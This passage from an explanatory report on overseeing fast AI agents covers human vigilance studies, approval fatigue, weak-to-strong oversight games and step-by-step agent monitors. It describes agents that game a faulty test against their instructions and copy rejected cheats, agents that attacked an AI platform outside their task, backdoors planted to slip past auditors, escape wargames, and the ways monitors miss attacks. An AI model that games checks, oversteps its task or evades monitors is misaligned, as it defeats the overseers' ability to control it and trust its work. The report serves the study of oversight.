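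Of the three conditions, AI agents most often meet that of a tolerable delay. A report or a software change can usually wait an hour, although an agent that defends a network against an attack cannot. An operator can let the agent work at full speed on a copy of the system and then move its changes to the real system in batches, much like the orders in a batch auction. Harm can then occur only at the transfer, where a blocking monitor has minutes or hours instead of milliseconds to check the changes. Automata can check them against the written rules in a fraction of that time. How much the remaining time helps depends on the person or AI model that reviews the batch, and a batch from a fast agent may contain more changes than a person can read.

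## Experiments with people and weaker models as monitors

The people or AI models that review a fast agent's work are usually slower than the agent, less able, or both. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people do this kind of monitoring, and AI researchers have begun to test weaker models as overseers of stronger ones.

### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British radar observers over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial, one step a second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps, and the observers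 had to report each skip.

The observers' detection rate fell after the first half-hour and stayed low. A half-hour break restored it fully. A telephone message urging the observers to try harder also helped, but warning them in advance of a supposed danger period did not. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, puts the loss at about 10% in the first half-hour, with a slower decline afterwards. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three early laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85% to 75% over a watch, and in the other two from around 70% to just over 50%, so even fresh observers missed many signals.

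People miss more signals when signals are rarer. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they also miss more, and respond more slowly, when the harmless events in between come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A person watching a log scroll past will therefore tend to do worse as the watched system speeds up. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that when analysts watch a console for signs of an attack, their performance typically starts to decline within 15 minutes, and in as little as 8 under demanding conditions.

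Researchers still disagree about what declines. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from an ordinary event, or they may become more reluctant to report signals. Greater reluctance is like raising the threshold h in the CUSUM test, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. *The vigilance decrement* traces this dispute to 1963, when two experiments gave opposite answers, and adds that some watchers may stop looking for a while. The cause matters because a supervisor may be able to make a watcher less reluctant by tolerating more false alarms, but this doesn't help a watcher who is daydreaming.

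Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, and the largest study of real work found no such decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts, in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. About 1 woman in 100 had cancer, close to the share of skips on Mackworth's clock. The experts' detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. In one part of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so it was not caused by easier cases coming last.

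These readers had several advantages over Mackworth's observers: they were specialists, they knew a miss could be fatal, and they chose their own pace and breaks. An image also stays available until the reader has finished with it, whereas a trading program keeps running while someone checks it. The result is encouraging for people who approve actions before they take effect, provided the work can wait, but it has little bearing on people who watch a live system. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of the decline in real work, compared with 608 indexed studies on the subject. Two of the four found a decline and two did not.

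### Taking over from a machine

When an automated car reaches a situation it can't handle, it may ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond, with 4,556 participants in total. The time was measured from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 76 metres. Averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

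Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, although few studies tested this. Drivers also took longer when they had more time available, so the averages partly reflect when drivers chose to act rather than how fast they could. Practice made the second take-over a full second faster than the first. Many of the experiments tested each driver repeatedly, so their averages probably understate how long a driver would take in a first emergency after months of uneventful automation.

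A monitor has to meet its deadline in the worst case, but these averages do not show how slow the slowest drivers are, and they leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

A fast response can also be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter take-over times were associated with harsher braking and steering and with moderately more crashes. This doesn't prove that haste caused the crashes, because the most dangerous situations may have both forced drivers to respond quickly and made crashes more likely.

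Braking for an obstacle is also about the simplest kind of takeover. Someone who takes over a chemical plant or a cloud service first has to work out what has gone wrong.

### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the tasks they are worst placed to do. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, knowledge that people acquire only by running the process, and an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this picture. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such time, and is likely to face an unusual situation that requires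 more skill than normal operation.

Mackworth found that people can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

Her most serious objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more data and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should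 prevail when the two disagree.

This is an argument supported by studies of operators, not an experiment, and its last step is too strong. People can recognise some bad results without being able to produce good ones. For example, a passenger who can't fly an aircraft can still see that it is heading for a mountain. The difficulty of the monitor's task therefore depends on the kind of mistake.

Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response to failures that do their damage within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For slower failures, she recommended regular hands-on practice or simulator training. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. If people have to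 check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn of a feedback loop in which careless oversight can affect the next model, because developers often train models on human feedback. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, but several recent experiments directly measure how carefully people supervise agents.

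### How carefully users approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. People then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, calls "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

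A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

An AI classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught 6. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped to 89.6%.

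Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this test, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Still, these objections are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, and they don't explain why people got worse as the session went on.

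People without a technical background also approve many actions they never asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's instructions. One group had to approve or reject each action, and approved 40% of those 7. About a third let the assistant read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

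In another group, an AI model first screened the actions and asked for approval of only 10, including all 7 that went too far. Participants still approved 46% of those 7.

The remaining participants wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never delete" or "ask before spending money". They did worst, letting through 60%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Yan added extra participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than a fully randomised one. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

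Often the request doesn't give the user enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A request to run a file called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The reports show how such problems happen, but not how common they are. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Whether it is safe to send a file, for example, may depend on what the agent put in it earlier.

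*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, which designers could mistake for trust and so ask for approval less often. Measurements by Anthropic, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

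Asking reviewers to check fewer requests can still improve oversight if those requests include enough of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and concludes that a reviewer who gets hundreds of requests may protect less well than one who gets five. It used no human subjects, but the figures from Anthropic's testers allow a rough check. Suppose reviewers catch 17% of the dangerous commands they see when they get few requests and 5% when they get many. If a filter passes on only a few requests, reviewers will catch more dangerous commands as long as those requests include at least 30% of them, since 17% of 30% is about 5%. Neither arrangement would be much of a safeguard, though, because reviewers would miss most of the dangerous commands in both.

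Users' responses also depend on what the agent asks them to approve. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They must reject some plans as a matter of taste, but they evidently engage more with a plan than with a command. A plan is also closer to the level at which Bainbridge thought people could still judge a computer's decisions. However, approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it.

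### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

AI models can read much faster than people, so a trusted but weaker model might be able to watch a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the gap in ability. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer (the "Guard") and an opponent that tries to get past it ("Houdini").

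They borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and a player rated 400 points lower wins 1 game in 11. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, both calculated from its results in the game. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

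The researchers expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once there is nothing left to learn. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always stops at 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, so once a model has found this strategy, greater intelligence does not improve its play.

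The four oversight games were harder, and greater general ability helped the two sides by different amounts.

| Game | The overseer's task | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find one hidden enemy | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Overseer | 51.7% |
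| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher figure doesn't show that oversight works much better there. Wargames has the lowest figure even though the overseer gains more from ability than its opponent does, because the overseer can improve faster and still be far behind.

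The percentages are estimates from straight lines fitted to the results. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10% figure seems to come from extending the lines to more capable models than those tested. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and they did not hide them any better. The steeper line for opponents thus reflects programming skill more than deception, and may not continue once nearly all backdoors work.

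Other results are mixed. Engels and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments also found that better judges can be more accurate, but on one of their own four sets of questions, neither side improved much with ability. Anthropic's classifier did far better than these estimates against plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks that the safety organisation Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements. Nobody has rated those attacks on the Elo scale, so the results don't contradict the estimates, but they show that a monitor can perform well against deliberate attacks on a particular kind of task.

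### Chains of overseers

A large gap in ability might be easier to cross in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that every step succeeds by multiplying together each step's chance of success. The percentages in the table assume the best number of steps.

Suppose that in an oversight game both sides gain one rating point for each point of general ability, and that the overseer has a 600-point advantage when the two are equally able. If the opponent is 800 points more able, it leads by 200 points, and direct oversight succeeds 24% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them splits oversight into two steps. The overseer then leads by 200 points at each step and wins each with probability 76%, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Four steps raise this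 to 68%, but eight lower it to 65% because each added step is another chance to fail.

A chain helps only if the task favours the overseer when both sides have equal ability. Without that advantage, a two-step chain across the same 800 points succeeds 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.0% for direct oversight.

The calculation also assumes that a model which has been successfully overseen can be trusted with the next step. But catching a model's backdoors shows only that it failed to deceive the overseer in that game, not that it is honest. The formula treats the steps as independent too, but similar models may share blind spots.

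Even a reliable chain can fail if people use it often enough. Engels and colleagues consider a case where every round of oversight carries the same risk of permanently losing control. With a 1% risk and one round a month, the chance of still being in control falls to 50% in 69 months, a little under six years.

### When checking is easier than doing

People often argue that, despite these results, a monitor can oversee a far more able system because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid, however intelligent the solver, by confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Lui Sha's sorting program relies on the same difference, since checking that a list is in order is quicker than sorting it.

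Mathematical proofs are the strongest case. If a proof is written in a formal language, a fairly simple program can confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, even if an AI model needed an ingenious idea to find the proof. The statement being proved may still be the wrong one, since a proof that a program never crashes does not show that it pays the right person.

A test suite, a set of inputs with their expected outputs, is a weaker check. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so a million tests cover one in 18 trillion. Tests are good at finding ordinary bugs, which typically affect many inputs, but poor at finding a fault that someone has hidden behind a single input. In the Backdoor Code game, a backdoor counted only if the program passed its original tests, so the auditor had to find it by reading the code. Mitchell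 and colleagues cite research in which developers assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, an assumption that fails for this kind of backdoor.

Checking a program for hidden flaws may be harder than planting one, because an auditor has to rule out every possible flaw before declaring the program safe. Debate is meant to make checking the easier task again. One model points to a particular flaw in the other's argument, and the judge only has to decide whether that flaw is real. Engels and colleagues point out that this depends on the debaters opposing each other, and that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

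Checking a decision can also take as much work as making it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Similarly, no quick test shows whether a business strategy or a legal argument is good, so a reviewer who wants more than a general impression has to redo much of the analysis. The ability gap that Engels and colleagues measured matters most for this kind of work, where the only test is someone's judgement.

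### Rare failures and long shifts

Failures were far more common in this section's experiments than they are in most real systems. Mackworth's clock skipped 36 times an hour, 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulation went too far, and every oversight game had an opponent trying to win. A well-run system may fail once in several months. People miss more signals when they are rarer, so the laboratory results probably overstate how many real failures people would catch.

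It is hard to say by how much. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, researchers need about a million requests to see 100 dangerous ones. The mammography study was that large, but cancer was 100 times more common in it than dangerous requests would be.

Airports address this problem by inserting artificial images of weapons among the real X-rays, so that screeners regularly have something to find and supervisors can measure how often they find it. In one such study cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, screeners who could work for up to an hour before a break detected as many threats as those limited to 20 minutes. But they also cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives, so good results on inserted images may not carry over to the real task.

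A company could plant harmless fake requests among an agent's real ones in the same way, which might even improve people's vigilance. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first practise with frequent signals later perform better even when signals become rare. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators distrust it, but that seems less of a problem if they know some failures are tests.

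The experiments were also too short to show the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, which builds up when people stop practising. Mackworth's longest sessions lasted two hours, and Yan's participants needed about 11 minutes on average. AI monitors don't tire in the same way, and Anthropic found that its classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. But Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps of oversight, so their success rates don't cover an agent that spreads a harmful plan over several days through actions that each look harmless on their own.

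## Experiments with programs that watch AI agents and robots

A monitor has to track an agent's whole run to catch a harmful plan spread over many harmless-looking actions, and it has to be fast enough to check every step. Researchers have recently tested small automata and lookup tables that need only a fraction of a millisecond, and have compared a lookup table with language models that judge each step.

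### Learning an automaton from past runs

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build an automaton from records of agents' runs rather than from written rules. They reduce each message or tool call to a short label such as "search" or "edit", and arrange the runs in a tree, where runs that begin alike share a branch. Then they merge all the points in the tree that follow the same kind of action, and drop most transitions that occurred only once.

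A run might consist of a user's request, a search, an edit, another search and the execution of a program. The tree has a separate point for each search. Merging these points leaves a single "search" state, with arrows to "edit" and "execute" and an arrow back from "edit". The finished automaton has one state for each kind of action, plus a starting state. Across twelve public collections of agent runs, the automata had between 7 and 43 states, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build.

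Such an automaton describes what agents usually do, not what they are allowed to do. Checking whether a run follows the known arrows was useless for predicting failure, because failing agents mostly follow them too. How much an agent looped was a better signal. In 2,000 attempts to fix software problems by the agent SWE-agent, failed runs contained 55 loops on average and successful ones 25. The monitor follows each run through the automaton, calculates a "cycle rate", and raises the alarm when the rate passes a threshold. Following a whole run takes 0.006 milliseconds.

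The table shows results for SWE-agent at four thresholds. The share of successful runs that were flagged can be calculated from the other figures and the share of runs that failed (84.3%).

| Cycle-rate threshold | Failing runs caught | Alarms that were real | Successful runs flagged | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | about 72% | 39% of the way through |
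| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | about 37% | 47% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | about 10% | 63% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% | 59% |

The top row is much less impressive than it looks. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 fail, and the monitor flags 718 of them. If 86.4% of its alarms are real, it also flags 113 of the 157 runs that succeed. If a program flagged every run, 84.3% of its alarms would be real. This is the base-rate problem in reverse, because failures were so common that almost any alarm was likely to be real.

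At stricter thresholds, the cycle rate does help distinguish failing runs from successful ones. At 0.917, the monitor caught 39% of failing runs and flagged only 10% of successful ones. At 0.957, it raised no false alarms, which would suit a program that resets the agent automatically. But the test contained only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%.

The method did not work everywhere. With a slightly more elaborate rule, alarms on airline customer-service tasks were right 1.27 times as often as random ones, but alarms on retail tasks were slightly worse than random. On a second collection of coding runs, the monitor caught every failure, but its alarms were no more accurate than random ones. In web browsing, successful agents looped more than failing ones, so an alarm triggered by a high cycle rate would tend to flag the successful ones.

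Cho and colleagues got better results from a trained classifier that also used message lengths and error rates in each state. Given one safe and one unsafe run from a collection of safety tests, it ranked the unsafe run as riskier 89% of the time. They also found that a single automaton built from four language models' customer-service runs fitted each model's runs. The available tools and tasks seem to determine the sequence of actions more than the model does, so engineers may not need a new automaton whenever they change the model. Predictions of failure carried over less well between models.

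An automaton of this kind stores only the last action. If an agent reads something, takes another action and then sends an email, the automaton cannot tell whether the agent read a public web page or a password file. Cho and colleagues also warn that an adversarial run can pass if its actions follow one another in the usual way.

### A lookup table for risk

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that summarizes an agent's history in three values. The first is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-level scale, and the second is the most powerful type of tool it has used, on a four-level scale. These two values can only rise. The third records, on a three-level scale, whether the agent's actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, reading passwords puts the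 agent at "elevated", and then making an irreversible network request puts it at "violated".

From 285 recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from each level to each other level in one step. An agent at the "mild" level stayed there with probability 0.74, rose to "elevated" with probability 0.13, and went straight to "violated" with probability 0.13. From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step was 0.07. The chance that an agent at "mild" reaches a violation within two steps is therefore

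0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.235

Continuing the calculation gives about a 46% probability of a violation within five steps. The monitor stores these probabilities in advance, so at each step it only has to update the agent's risk level, look up the corresponding probability, and compare it with a threshold.

The risk varied between tasks. In research and communication tasks, an agent at "mild" had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was under 5% at every level. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each of four kinds of task.

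Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with a simple keyword rule and with a language model that judged each step. They used 72 runs, 38 of which ended in a violation.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% | under 0.01 ms |
| Language model, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% | 588 ms |
| Language model with the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% | 646 ms |
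| Lookup table | 94.7% | 11.8% | under 0.01 ms |

The lookup table also raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, early enough to block the harmful action. Giving the language model more context made little difference. It caught two more violating runs but also flagged three more safe ones.

This comparison favours the lookup table, because its rules also determined which runs counted as violations. The rules check whether the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email said. If the agent had removed the private details, a language model that approved the email would still have been marked wrong.

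A bigger problem is that the kind of task predicts the outcome almost as well as the monitor does. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in all 100 research and communication runs and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A program that raised the alarm at the start of every run of the first two kinds, without watching the agent at all, would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The lookup table has the advantage of waiting until the agent has taken some risk, so the agent can do part of its job. But the experiment gives little evidence that tracking individual steps improves detection. A fair test would need tasks of the same kind in which some runs go wrong and others don't.

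### The cost of asking a language model

A language model can read the email, which a lookup table can't, but it takes longer. At 0.6 seconds a step, it adds 12 seconds to a run of 20 steps. That delay hardly matters to someone waiting for a report, but it can matter a great deal for a robot. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct decision may be useless if the safety check delays it when only milliseconds are available. The amount of reading can also grow quickly if the model rereads the whole run at every step. In a run of 25 steps, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 step records, compared with 25 if it read each record once.

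Designers can reduce the cost by using a cheap check on every action and an expensive one only where the cheap check finds something suspicious. If the cheap check costs 1 and passes 2% of actions to a check that costs 100, the average cost per action is

1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3

Running the heavier check on every action would use an average of 100 units of compute per action. The saving depends mainly on how few actions the lighter check passes on to the heavier one, because passing on 10% would raise the average to 11 units.

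SafetyDrift already works in two stages. Fixed rules classify about 85% of steps, and a language model classifies the remaining 15%. If each call to the language model takes as long as the 588-millisecond judge in the table, the average is about 88 milliseconds per step. The published time of under 0.01 milliseconds evidently excludes these calls.

The average delay can also understate how long suspicious actions wait. If every action gets a 1-millisecond check and the 2% that look suspicious also get a 600-millisecond check, the average wait is 13 milliseconds, but the suspicious actions, which are the most likely to cause harm, wait 601. This only slows the work if the monitor blocks actions until they are checked, but a monitor that checks actions after they happen may finish the second check too late.

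The first check also limits how many bad actions the two checks can catch together. If it sends 90% of bad actions to the second check, and the second recognises 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%. Even a perfect second check would raise this only to 90%. It therefore makes sense to have the first check send more actions, even if many are harmless, as long as the second can handle the volume.

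### When acting on an alarm makes things worse

A correct alarm may come too late to help, and a false one may interrupt work that was going well. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on simulated robot arms controlled by AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps, so they could go back to a saved point and either let the robot carry on or make it freeze, release its grip if necessary and back away before carrying on. They tried each option several times with small random disturbances, producing 128,340 continuations from 1,562 original runs.

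In one set of 481 runs, 66 failed. For 52 of these failures, no saved point gave the robot an even chance of success if it simply carried on. With the scripted recovery, 33 of the 66 had at least one such point, and the last one typically came at step 64 of 220. One simple monitor raised the alarm when the arm had made no progress for a while, which happened at step 133 on average, usually too late to save the attempt.

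A late alarm can still save time if the operator stops the robot and starts again. To find out whether this is worthwhile, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues take the cost of one reset as their unit, and price time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. Their figures for the monitor above work out as follows for 1,000 runs:

- About 137 runs fail, and the monitor catches 121 of them. Stopping at step 133 instead of step 220 saves 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so the total saving is only about 11 resets.
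- A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to be reset and must repeat a task that it would have completed.
- The monitor can therefore afford about 9 false alarms among the 863 successful runs, or 1%. It actually raised 63, or 7.25%, at a cost of about 78 resets.

Acting on the alarms therefore wasted about seven times as much as it saved. Even a detector that recognised every failing run at the first step would need a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.0 to 3.3% to avoid wasting more than it saved.

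Standard tests did not reveal this. Five measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 combinations of monitor and test set had clearly lower total costs than never intervening. The detection scores were misleading partly because every failed run lasted until the time limit. A program that just counted steps could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly, but not until the run was over or nearly over.

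The result depends on failures being fairly rare and doing little damage. When the researchers weakened the robot's controller so that it failed more often, one type of monitor lowered total losses in three of six tests. The simulated failures also wasted only time. If each failing run had caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets after the alarm, the monitor in the example would have broken even. Leaking a customer database costs a company far more than restarting an AI agent, so the company could reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent a leak.

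Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the losses from the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not produce a clear gain with the unweakened controllers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies of language-model agents. In one, interventions rescued some failing runs but disrupted some successful ones. In the other, better risk estimates did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

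More specific help can work better. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a failed run to find the step that caused the failure, then gives the agent guidance for its next attempt. This repaired 49 of 83 failed banking tasks, compared with 22 when the agent just tried again. Correcting the agent during the new attempt accounted for about 10 of the 49, and it helped because agents soon stopped following guidance they received only at the start. Just after receiving it, 99% complied, but by the thirteenth tool call about half had broken it.

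AgentTether steps in only after a run has failed, and in these tests the benchmark identified the failed runs. It therefore never interrupted a run that was about to succeed. Such interruptions were the main drawback in RESCUE. A monitor in ordinary use rarely has such a reliable signal of failure.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All of these monitors follow one run at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows what such a monitor can miss when agents work together. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade working around that test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Some agents cheated by writing code that produced the wrong answer just for the faulty test.

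Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more when the record contained an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

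A company that tested the first model alone would therefore greatly underestimate how often it cheats in a team. Catching a cheat also did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measures. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record (34%) cheated too, nearly all of them after reading a cheat labelled "rejected". The agents could see that the reviewer disapproved, but the record still contained working code that passed the test.

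Like a computer worm, cheating spreads if each case leads to more than one new case on average. If six agents read every program and 34% copy a rejected cheat, each cheat leads to about two more, so cheating spreads even though the reviewer catches nearly all of it. With six readers, the chance of copying would have to fall below one in six to stop the growth. This estimate is rough because the reviewer experiment used smaller groups and a few agents would have cheated anyway. A blocking monitor that kept rejected programs out of the record would prevent other agents from reading them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread.

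Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the unlabelled programs of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. After finding one cheat, a monitor with a record of which agents read whose programs could check that agent's neighbours first.

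Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. In this setting, the time to harm ends when the automatic check accepts the cheat. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%.

How long the effect lasts is less clear. Within the same conversation, agents that had read an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

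The experiments used only programming tasks with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. There are signs of similar behaviour outside the laboratory. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes an agent from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents shared an improvised message board and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but that its peers were taking part. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly agents influence one another, since those that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. A capable model may also behave differently when monitored, so its record under a monitor may not show what it does without one.

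### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A second monitor helps only where it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the results. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written programs also fail independently, using 27 versions written from one specification. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, reports that each version went through a million automated tests. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more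 failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence, though only for the problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal.

The effect on a pair of monitors can be large even if they share few mistakes. Suppose each misses 1% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action with probability

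0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

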